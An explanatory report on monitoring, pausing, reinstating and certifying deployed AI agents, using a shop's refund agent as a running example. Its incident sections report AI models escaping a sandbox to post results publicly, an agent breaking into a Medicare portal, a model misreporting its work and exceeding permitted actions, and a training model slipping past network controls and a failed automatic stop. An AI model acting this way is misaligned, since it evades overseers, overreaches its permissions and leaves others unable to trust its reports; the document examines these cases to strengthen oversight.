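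The shop can gather evidence for the $500 limit before raising the agent's limit from $50. In the meantime, the agent proposes larger refunds, and staff, who already handle these claims, check and pay them. If customers make 100 such claims a day, 299 correct proposals in a row would take three days and support an error rate of at most 1%. At $300 a mistake, that could still mean an average loss of $300 a day from the larger claims. If the shop allocates half of its $200 daily loss limit to these claims, it needs about 900 correct proposals in a row, which would take nine days. The manager can then approve the new limit, the administrator can change the payment system, and the nightly test can request $501 instead of $51.

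## Restricting, pausing and reinstating a running agent

Suppose the nightly tests show that the refund agent is refusing a quarter of valid lost-parcel claims. The shop could switch the agent off, but then customers would have to wait for staff even for the 90% of its tasks that don't involve lost parcels. The shop has five possible responses, from mildest to most drastic.

| Response | When it fits | Who can order it | Main cost |
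|---|---|---|---|
| More human review | One kind of task has got worse, or evidence is missing | The agent's owner | Staff time and slower answers |
| Fewer tools or lower limits | The danger comes from one action | The owner or the engineer on duty | Some tasks go to staff |
| Return to an earlier version | The fault arrived with a release | The release team | Customers lose the new version's improvements |
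| Suspension | Harm continues and nobody can confine it to one action | **Anyone on duty** | Every task goes to staff or waits |
| Retirement | The agent has no owner, or can't meet its requirements | The manager who approved it | The service ends for good |

Human review works best when the shop knows which tasks to review. At three minutes per task, staff would need ten hours a day to review the 200 lost-parcel claims, 20 hours for all 400 refunds and 100 hours for all 2,000 tasks. They also have to check each answer before the customer receives it if they are to prevent mistakes rather than just count them. Reviewing is also tiring. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security operations centres, where analysts go through alerts all day. Extra review is therefore better suited to a short-lived problem than to a permanent weakness.

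A lower limit needs no attention once the payment system enforces it. Reducing the refund limit from $50 to $10 would cut the agent's maximum daily payout from $100,000 to $20,000. But setting limits relies on people being able to predict the failure, as Srikumar and Nguyen point out. For example, a $10 limit would not help a customer whose claim the agent wrongly refuses.

Suspension is the safest response when nobody understands the fault, but the shop needs a plan for handling the agent's work. If an employee takes six minutes to handle a request from start to finish, 2,000 requests take 200 hours, which is an eight-hour day for 25 people. Few shops have 25 people to spare, so most customers would have to wait.

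If nobody will take charge of an agent like the one in the aerospace company's legal department, the organisation should retire it. The organisation has to withdraw every credential, or an agent that nobody watches could keep its access. It should keep the test results and logs, because customers may dispute a refund months later.

More people should be able to stop the agent than to restart it. If an engineer suspends a healthy agent at night, the shop loses a few hours of service, but restarting a faulty one may repeat the harm. Whoever restarts the agent therefore needs to see evidence that the fault is gone.

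### What a return to an earlier version restores

Suppose the payment company changes its refund tool on Monday so that customers receive store credit instead of money. The shop releases version 13 of its agent on Tuesday, and complaints arrive on Wednesday. The team blames version 13 and goes back to version 12. Customers still get store credit, because both versions call the same tool on the payment company's server.

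| Part of the service | Does a return to version 12 restore it? |
|---|---|
| Code, instructions and guardrails | Yes |
| Rented model | Only if the provider still offers the certified version |
| Remote payment tool | **No** |
| Refund policy | Only if the shop kept the old text and puts it back |
| Permissions | No, someone has to reset them |
| The agent's notes from earlier tasks | Only if the shop saved a copy |
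| Refunds already paid | No |

Version 12 could even do worse than version 13. If the payment company has renamed one of the tool's inputs, version 13 may use the new name while version 12 still uses the old one. Before sending customers back to version 12, the shop should compare everything that version depends on with the certified configuration and make one test refund. This takes minutes, and the shop can run the stored cases that night.

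### Tasks that the agent has not finished

If a refund conversation lasts ten minutes on average, the agent has about 14 in progress at any moment (2,000 tasks a day divided by 1,440 minutes, times ten). An agent that handles as many tasks but spends six hours on each would have 500 in progress.

Engineers often drain a service before they stop it, which means that they send it no new work and let it finish what it has started. This is suitable for a planned retirement. It is a bad idea if the agent is paying strangers, because the next payment may be one of the unfinished tasks. In that case the shop should block payments first and then sort the open conversations:

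- If the agent has not yet decided, staff take over the conversation.
- If it has decided but not paid, staff check the decision before anyone pays.
- If it has requested a payment and received no confirmation, staff look in the payment system's log before paying again.
- If it has paid but not sent the email, staff send the email.

The shop can do this only if it saves each task's progress outside the agent. It should also tell customers that a person has taken over, since some will otherwise start a second claim.

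### A registry that controls promotion and retirement

An organisation with dozens of agents needs one place that shows which of them may run. Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, propose using an agent registry for this, a central list that many companies already keep as a catalogue. In their design, the registry changes an agent's state when test results justify it, and other software checks the registry before using the agent. Kang, who works at the cloud services company DoiT International, and Wang built their version on Amazon's AgentCore platform.

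| State | What it means | How an agent gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Development only | Someone registers it, or a critical failure such as a data breach sends it back |
| Approved | It may run in a test environment or a canary | It passes every gate |
| Published | It serves real users, and other agents can find it | It keeps passing over several rounds, **and a person signs off** |
| Deprecated | It is getting worse or has a successor, and its users get a warning | Its scores fall, a newer version passes, or its evidence gets too old |
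| Retired | It serves nobody, but its test history remains | The grace period ends, its users have moved, and its traffic has stopped |

A gate is a minimum standard that the agent's results must meet. Kang and Wang require scores of at least 0.90 for correctness and for using the right tools, 0.80 for keeping to the source material, and 0.70 for helpfulness. The agent must also answer within 15 seconds and give harmful answers at most 5% of the time. Software can demote a published agent automatically. A deprecated agent can return to the published state after passing every gate again and receiving a new approval.

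The registry also checks the age of each agent's last evaluation. If it is older than a set limit, which was seven days in the trial, the registry marks the agent as stale and starts a new evaluation. A pass resets the clock, and a failure makes the agent deprecated. The agent stays published and continues to serve users until the result arrives. Elsewhere in the paper, Kang and Wang list excessive staleness as a reason for demotion, but the procedure has no step for an evaluation that never finishes, for example because the grader is down. An organisation that adopts the procedure should add a deadline for the result.

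A deprecated agent has a 30-day grace period before it retires, so that its users can move to something else. That is sensible when a better version replaces a good one, but far too long when the agent is faulty. If the refund agent wrongly refused 50 customers a day, 1,500 people could lose out during the grace period. The design has an emergency route back to draft, but only for critical failures, and wrong refusals might not count as critical. The shop should give the grace period only to working agents that are being replaced.

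It is also unclear whether other agents can find a deprecated one. Under Kang and Wang's definition, it stays in search results with a warning, but in their trial the search returned only published agents. Neither behaviour would affect the refund agent much, because its customers reach it through the shop's website rather than the registry. A demotion would stop payments only if the website or the payment system checked the agent's state.

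### What the registry trial tested

Kang and Wang tried the registry on six agents for personnel questions, built by deploying each of three models in two ways. Each agent answered five prompts using invented data. Four of the agents were published. The two that ran on Amazon's Nova Pro stayed at "approved" because they were much less helpful in longer conversations, where the model scored 0.22.

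No agent's evidence got too old during the trial, so Kang and Wang backdated the timestamps, and the registry flagged the agents correctly. No published agent failed either, so they simulated the demotion by asking what would have happened if Nova Pro had already been published. The trial therefore shows that the software can change an agent's state, but not that it would catch a real decline in time. Kang and Wang present it as a check of the architecture, not as statistical evidence.

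In their results, a Nova Pro agent has a "pass" with a correctness score of 0.80, although the gate is 0.90. The only explanation in their note is that Nova Pro passed with the lowest margins, and a later table gives the model a correctness of 1.00. The mistake did no harm here because the agent stayed unpublished for another reason. But a registry that promotes agents automatically has to compare scores with the gate correctly, and the shop could test this by submitting an agent that should fail.

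Even a perfect score on five prompts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 55% (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). A gate of 0.90 therefore suggests more precision than such a short test can provide.

The claim that such checks cost almost nothing also depends on the size of the test. Kang and Wang put the cost of evaluations at $2.10 a month for each agent, compared with $84 for 10,000 conversations with the agent that used Claude Sonnet 4. The $2.10 pays for five prompts, each scored in ten ways, four times a month. At the same price per prompt, the 59 prompts needed to support a 95% success rate would cost about $25 a month, or 30% of the cost of the conversations. That may still be good value, but an organisation should budget for it.

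### How OpenAI and Anthropic stopped models in 2026

AI laboratories have had more practice than most companies at stopping a model in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that works alone for very long periods, which the company first released to a limited group of its own staff. Tests before this release had not shown how hard the model would try to get around obstacles. For one task, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. Instead, it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly on GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions required.

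OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that checks the whole task rather than each action separately. If the model seems to be evading a limit, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

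The pause couldn't undo the effects of the GitHub post. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method in it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it.

The monitor also lets the user decide whether the agent should continue, even though the user wants the task finished. That may work for a researcher at OpenAI, but a customer waiting for a refund would always choose to continue. At the shop, the agent's owner or a member of staff has to decide.

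Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it in response to a US government order issued on 12 June. The order required the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood the reason to be a reported way of bypassing the model's safeguards. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

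Customers had no time to prepare. Vercel, which routes its customers' requests to many models, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" access would return. If the refund agent had used Fable 5, the shop would have lost the model on a Friday evening and gone without it for 19 days. Anthropic's other models still worked, but the shop could have switched to one safely only if it had already tested the agent with that model. This alone justifies certifying a second configuration.

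Nobody stopped the agent that entered an Australian government website in June, because nobody noticed it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates from documents released in parliament in November:

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending, breaks into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer |
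| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in an inbox for tips from the public, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. It said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that Australia's prime minister complained about the late notice and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

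This internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public product, so we can't infer from this case how often customers' agents break into websites. The case does show that a suspension procedure is useless if the problem goes undetected, and that a warning can sit in an inbox for a day and a half. The payment company might similarly announce a change to its refund tool by emailing an address that the shop checks once a week.

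OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra at a much easier point, before its planned October release. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not accurately report what it had done in some internal tests, and that it tended to go beyond the work it was permitted to do. OpenAI lost time and perhaps sales, but no customer had built anything on the model, so none had to replace it or sort out unfinished tasks.

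Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the company had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A model that gives up less easily finishes more work, but it may also try harder to get past a refusal. A shop with a persistent new agent should check what the agent does when the payment system refuses a refund.

### What has to be true before an agent returns

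An agent that passed its tests and then failed in use can probably pass the same tests again. The shop therefore needs a new test based on the failure and has to run it enough times. OpenAI replayed a small set of its incidents with the new monitor in place. It reports, without giving numbers, that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that it judged all the missed ones to be minor. It also notes that a model does not take the same action in every replay.

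For that reason, a single clean replay is weak evidence. If the refund agent still wrongly refuses a quarter of lost-parcel claims, the shop has to replay 11 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. For a fault that appears in one run out of ten, it needs 29 replays.

A repair can also cause new problems. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that this filter also flags more harmless requests in ordinary programming work. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. If a customer had certified an agent on Fable 5 in June, the old test results no longer fully cover the service, because it kept its name but has a different filter and uses another model to answer some requests.

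The 99% figure applies to one known technique and provides little evidence about others. If the shop adds a rule against one fraudster's wording, it should also test wordings the fraudster has not tried.

Operators can reinstate agents in stages. After tightening security in August, OpenAI assessed its workloads one by one and let each resume once its environment met the new standard, though a significant number remained paused, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The refund agent could return to answering questions about late parcels on Monday and resume paying refunds on Thursday, after staff had checked a few days of its proposed payments.

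Someone other than the team that made the repair should check it. OpenAI paused work with its most capable models again in September and resumed on 1 October, after using groups of AI agents to look for ways out of its environments and repairing the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. At the shop, a colleague from another team could run the new test cases in an afternoon.

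### Stopping or continuing when evidence is missing

A confirmed failure gives the shop grounds to act, but the decision is harder when the grader has been down for three days and the verdict is undecidable. The shop has to decide in advance whether the agent stops unless someone shows it is ready, or keeps running until someone shows it is not.

The choice between stopping an agent and letting it run depends on the losses each could cause. Let q be the chance that a serious fault has appeared unnoticed, L the daily loss from such a fault, and S the daily loss from stopping the agent. Letting it run causes an average loss of q × L a day, so stopping it causes a smaller loss when q is greater than S/L.

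If staff cost $30 an hour and spend six minutes on each request, S is $6,000 a day for the refund agent. The table sets L to the worst possible loss, in which every task ends in a full refund.

| Refund limit | Worst loss a day | Stopping is cheaper if the chance of such a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20,000 | **30%** |
| $50 | $100,000 | 6% |
| $500 | $1,000,000 | **0.6%** |

The shop rarely knows q well, but it can often tell whether q is closer to 30% or to 0.6%. The table also shows why lowering the limit is a useful first response to missing evidence, since the shop can then reasonably keep the agent running while someone repairs the tests.

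A sum of money doesn't measure the harm to people who can't wait. Suppose a hospital's agent books transport for patients who need dialysis three times a week. If the agent stops because a test server failed on Saturday, patients lose their rides even though the agent was working properly. If it keeps running with an unnoticed fault, some of them may still miss their rides. The hospital can stop the agent safely only if a dispatcher has an up-to-date list of bookings and has practised working from it.

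Anthropic made a similar objection to the suspension of Fable 5, arguing that a narrow bypass did not justify withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but its tests showed that several less capable models could find the same software weaknesses, so the suspension removed little danger while every user lost access. This happened partly because Anthropic could not cut off only the users named in the order. Similarly, a shop that can't switch off refunds separately must shut down the whole agent to stop one payment.

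There is still a good argument for stopping by default. If the agent keeps its permissions without evidence, nobody has much reason to repair a broken test quickly, and an attacker can gain time by disabling the tests. Stopping the agent gives its owner a reason to get the tests working again quickly. However, it also turns every false alarm into an outage. If each of nine conditions caused one false alarm a year, and each alarm took four hours to resolve, the agent would be down for 36 hours a year. People affected by these outages may start to ignore the rule or loosen the conditions.

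For most agents, the best rule sets a different default for each action when evidence is missing. The refund agent could keep answering questions about the policy for a week. It could keep paying refunds for 48 hours, after which staff would have to approve each one. It should immediately lose the ability to export customer records.

The shop has to write down these limits, and who will apply them, before anything goes wrong. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's own policy might already have required it to pause development. A month later, OpenAI had paused some work because of the risks it saw in its coming Astra model, while Anthropic said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were deciding about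 their own models, and a pause could delay a release.

Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The tools are designed to pause that activity automatically if nobody can resolve the alert in time. A fixed time limit is a good compromise because it gives people a chance to dismiss a false alarm but doesn't let them postpone the decision for days.

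Such a rule still depends on being able to stop the agent. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but Mint reports that the run ended only about two and a half hours later. The automatic stop had failed and engineers had to end the run by hand, according to Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, an Israeli news report that cites Fortune.

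The shop can check that its own switch works by raising a false alert on the test system once a month and measuring how long the agent can still make payments afterwards.

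## What laws and certification schemes require after release

The shop set its own time limits for the refund agent. Governments and certification bodies have set rules for other products that keep changing after approval, and the table compares six sets of these rules. A shop can choose to apply for certification under two of them, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. None of the other four clearly applies to the refund agent. They cover high-risk AI systems in the European Union, medical devices and government cloud services in the United States, and the largest model developers.

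| Regime | What it assesses | How long the result lasts | What calls for a new assessment | What continues after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk AI system with a stated purpose | No fixed end if the provider assesses itself; four or five years at most for an outside body's certificate | A substantial modification | The provider collects performance data, and the user monitors the system |
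| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A medical device, with a list of future changes | No expiry date | A significant change outside the list | Quality controls and reports of injuries and malfunctions |
| FedRAMP | The security of a cloud service | **One year between outside assessments** | A move to another certification class | Checks every few days or every month, and a report every quarter |
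| ISO/IEC 42001 | The way an organisation manages AI | Three years | The certifier decides after hearing of a change | An outside audit every year |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | **12 months** | Depends on the agent and versions that the certificate names | Technical tests at least every three months |
| Illinois SB 315 | A large model developer's compliance with the law | One year between audits, from 2028 | A new or substantially modified model needs a new public report | A yearly review of the developer's safety framework |

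### The EU AI Act and substantial modification

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026). Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider can do this without an outside body.

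These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same organisation continues to use the system (European Commission's *Article 43*). The European Commission's *Recital 128* defines this as a change in the system's intended purpose or a change that may affect its compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, and treats the modified system as a new one.

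Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. The definition of a substantial modification, in Article 3(23), leaves out more changes, because it covers only those that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. A provider could therefore argue that adding a planned new tool is not a substantial modification either. How this works for agents is still unsettled. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, includes a case in which a general-purpose system in a high-risk field gains the ability to act as an agent.

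Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Neither article sets an interval for retesting.

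A company that builds an agent on a rented model and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer. A company that buys a finished agent is only the deployer, but under Article 25 it becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. So an employer that adds one tool to a recruitment agent it bought could become responsible for the agent's whole conformity assessment.

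### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The FDA lets makers of medical devices describe future changes to their AI software in a predetermined change control plan, and authorises those changes as part of the first application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

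*FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) lists three parts of a plan: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact. The shop could write such a plan for its new export tool before anyone builds it.

| Part of the plan | What the shop could write for the export tool |
|---|---|
| Planned change | The agent may save the signed-in customer's own record to that customer's account, if the customer asks for it |
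| Method | Testers make 299 attempts to obtain another customer's record, and none succeeds. The agent then fails fewer than 12 of the 300 stored refund cases. If it misses either mark, the tool stays off |
| Impact | A wrong export would expose personal data. The model never receives the file, so it can't email it to anyone |

If the finished tool matches the description and passes, the shop can turn it on under the existing approval. If the tool can export any customer's record, the plan doesn't cover it, and the agent's owner has to make a new decision.

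The plan is only useful if it is this specific. Under a plan that allowed "further customer-service tools", the payment company's option to refund a different card might take effect without a new decision. Nobody at the shop could have planned for that option, so advance approval suits the team's own changes much better than unexpected changes by a supplier. The shop could still approve a few kinds of supplier change in advance. For example, it could accept new optional inputs as long as its client refuses every request that uses them.

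The EU rules would probably lead to a similar result if the refund agent were a high-risk system. The shop assessed the agent for settling refund claims, and answering requests for personal data is a different purpose. Access to customer records could also affect whether the system meets the Act's security requirements. The exception for learning systems doesn't apply, because the agent would not acquire the tool by learning. Unless the shop had planned and assessed the tool at the start, it should expect to repeat the conformity assessment. The main difference is that the FDA reviews a device maker's plan, while most providers of Annex III systems would review their own.

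This agent may fall outside both regimes. It isn't a medical device, and paying refunds doesn't clearly match any of the high-risk uses above. Data protection law still applies to the customer records, whatever the agent's status under the AI Act.

### How FedRAMP handles evidence and change

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for certifying the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. It has two types of certification. Rev5 uses an established catalogue of security controls, and the newer 20x uses a set of security indicators that providers are expected to check largely automatically. Both types are divided into classes, and Class D is the most demanding. FedRAMP launched new rules in June 2026 and is phasing them in through 2027.

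FedRAMP's 2026 rules replace the term "continuous monitoring" with "ongoing certification". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP had criticised the old approach as little more than periodic scanning for vulnerabilities. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) now requires providers to check regularly that their systems still work as their documents describe. Providers with a 20x certificate must check machines and software every seven days in Class B and every three days in Class C, while those under Rev5 must do so every month. Providers must check other parts of the service, such as staff procedures, every three months.

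Two of these rules would be useful for any agent. An out-of-date description of a security control counts as a vulnerability, and so does a failure in the process for finding vulnerabilities. If the refund agent's nightly tests stopped, the shop would have to treat that as a defect to repair, even if nothing else was wrong.

FedRAMP also sets age limits for evidence. A provider applying for a certificate must have run its own checks within the previous seven days and, for Classes B to D, had an outside assessment within the previous three months. If the assessment is older than that but no more than nine months old, an assessor may refresh it by reviewing only what has changed since (FedRAMP, 2026). The shop could likewise retest selectively when its results are moderately old and fully once they pass a fixed age limit.

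Cloud providers used to need the government's permission for significant changes. Since February 2026 they have been able to notify their customers instead, as FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced. The notice depends on the type of change, and FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) gives examples that involve AI.

| Type of change | Example | When customers hear of it |
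|---|---|---|
| Routine | Refreshing an access token | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service, without exposing agencies' data to new services | **Within 10 business days after the change** |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects agencies' data in a new way | 30 business days before work starts, again 10 business days before, and after it finishes |
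| New certification class | Moving from Class B to Class C | The provider needs a new assessment |

The export tool would resemble a transformative change, because it uses customer data in a new way. Switching to a new model could count as only an adaptive change, so a customer might not hear of it for two weeks. If the new model failed two more tasks in every hundred than the old one, the shop would have 560 extra failures before the notice arrived. FedRAMP's rules are meant to protect security rather than the quality of refunds, but the example shows why the shop should ask its suppliers for notice before a change.

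FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) places duties on customers as well as providers. Providers must send a report every three months. Each agency must review it and judge for itself whether changes in the service affect the risk the agency agreed to accept, even if the service has a certificate.

### Certificates that a shop can choose

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. To certify an organisation, an auditor checks whether it has policies, assigned responsibilities and a process for dealing with risks. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller outside check, called a surveillance audit, in each of the years before renewal. The certificate can show that the shop has a process for approving new tools, but not that version 13 of the refund agent pays the right customers.

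Certification bodies also have rules for changes between audits. The healthcare certifier AACI, for example, requires clients to report changes and then decides whether another audit is needed. If a client wants to extend the scope of its certificate, AACI's *Changes that affect the certificate* requires an additional audit, either on its own or as part of one already scheduled. These rules are general, not specific to ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation certified to that standard would need to ask its own certifier whether it must report a new agent or a new tool for an existing one.

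AIUC-1, a standard published by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is closer to what the shop needs because it covers the agent itself. The certificate lasts 12 months but stays valid only if the agent has technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a certified seller of customer-service agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that lists certified companies in its registry, describes these tests as red-teaming, in which testers attack the agent to find its weaknesses. Getting the first certificate typically takes four to ten weeks.

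The tests check, for example, whether an agent invents answers, leaks data, uses tools unsafely or obeys malicious instructions hidden in text. *AIUC-1*, by Sensiba, a firm that carries out the audits, explains that the auditor sends its report to AIUC, which then issues the certificate. All three descriptions come from organisations with a stake in the scheme.

*AIUC-1 Explained*, by the security vendor Mindgard, includes a consultant's objection that the same company both certifies agents and insures them. An insurer has a reason to be strict because it pays when a certified agent causes a loss, but it may also sell more insurance if more agents pass. A buyer therefore has reason to read the auditor's findings as well as check for certification.

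The buyer also needs to know what the auditor tested. Suppose the shop buys a certified customer-service agent and connects it to its own payment tool. If the auditor tested the agent with a different payment tool, or with none, the certificate provides little evidence about how the agent will handle refunds in the shop. The shop should ask which model version and tools the last quarterly test covered, and compare the answer with the configuration it plans to run.

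### What Illinois requires of model developers

Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, regulates the companies that train the models. It became law in July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers who use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, with heavier duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models exceed that training threshold today. A shop that rents one of them does not become a developer under the law.

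Illinois requires each large developer to have a public framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. The developer must review it every year, publish material changes within 30 days, and release a report before offering a new or substantially modified model (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York have similar laws, but Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported to independently verified compliance.

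The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer is in substantial compliance, so a developer can pass despite a minor lapse (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)).

These reports may help the shop notice a new model, but they can't replace its own tests. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires the developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer therefore sets the criteria, and the law concerns catastrophic risks, so a formatting change that makes the refund agent fail half its tasks could easily fall short of them. The Illinois auditor would also have no reason to look at the shop's permissions, tools or refund policy.

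### Yearly audits and tools that change every day

Yearly audits will find most changes too late. On average, a harmful change would occur six months before the next yearly audit, or a month and a half before the next quarterly one. If it caused 40 extra failures a day, there would be about 7,300 failures before the yearly audit or 1,800 before the quarterly one, compared with 20 before a reliable daily check.

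If the refund agent's four tools were updated at the pace of the public packages mentioned earlier, each quarterly audit would also have to cover about 24 releases, and each yearly audit about 96. The combination of tools an auditor assesses on the day of the visit may last only a few days.

An outside auditor can test whether a company's own monitoring finds changes, rather than trying to find every change directly. A yearly visit suits this task better, because the monitoring process should change much less often than the tools. FedRAMP took this approach in the pilot for its 20x certificates. Under FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, assessors examine whether the provider's automatic and human checks are effective, complete and trustworthy, and whether they cover the whole service. Assessors may not rely on screenshots or copies of settings, except to judge the process that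 produced them.

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), part of the current rules, treats whether a safeguard exists and whether it works as separate questions. For a firewall, the provider has to show that the firewall's rules are in place and that they block traffic. An auditor at the shop could likewise check that the $50 limit is in place and use the $51 test refund to see whether it works.

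To test the monitoring, the auditor could make ten changes to the shop's test system without telling the agent's team, such as raising the refund limit, rewording a tool's description, or stopping the grader. If the monitoring misses three in ten such changes, and the misses are independent, it would catch all ten only about 3% of the time. The auditor could also ask the shop for its record of each past release, using a list from the payment company so that the shop can't improve its result by leaving a release out.

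The shop should run these tests itself, but other people have less reason to trust the result, because the shop's staff chose the conditions, the stored cases and the pass marks, and because the shop saves about $6,000 in staff time for every day the agent keeps running. Even an honest team can overlook a fault it built into its own checks, as happened with the release pipeline that accepted empty identity fields.

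Outside auditors often have a conflict of interest because the company they audit pays them. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, describes the bill's provisions on the auditor's independence, payment and access to unredacted documents. FedRAMP's pilot rules addressed part of the problem by leaving the certification decision to FedRAMP. The assessor reported its findings but could not recommend whether to certify the service.

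An audit can also miss a process that stops working after the visit. FedRAMP therefore requires providers with a 20x certificate to keep a history of at least six months of results in Class C and 18 months in Class D. With a similar history, the shop's auditor could see that the nightly tests had stopped for three weeks in March, and check whether, after 48 hours, the agent had lost its permission to pay refunds, as the shop's rule requires.
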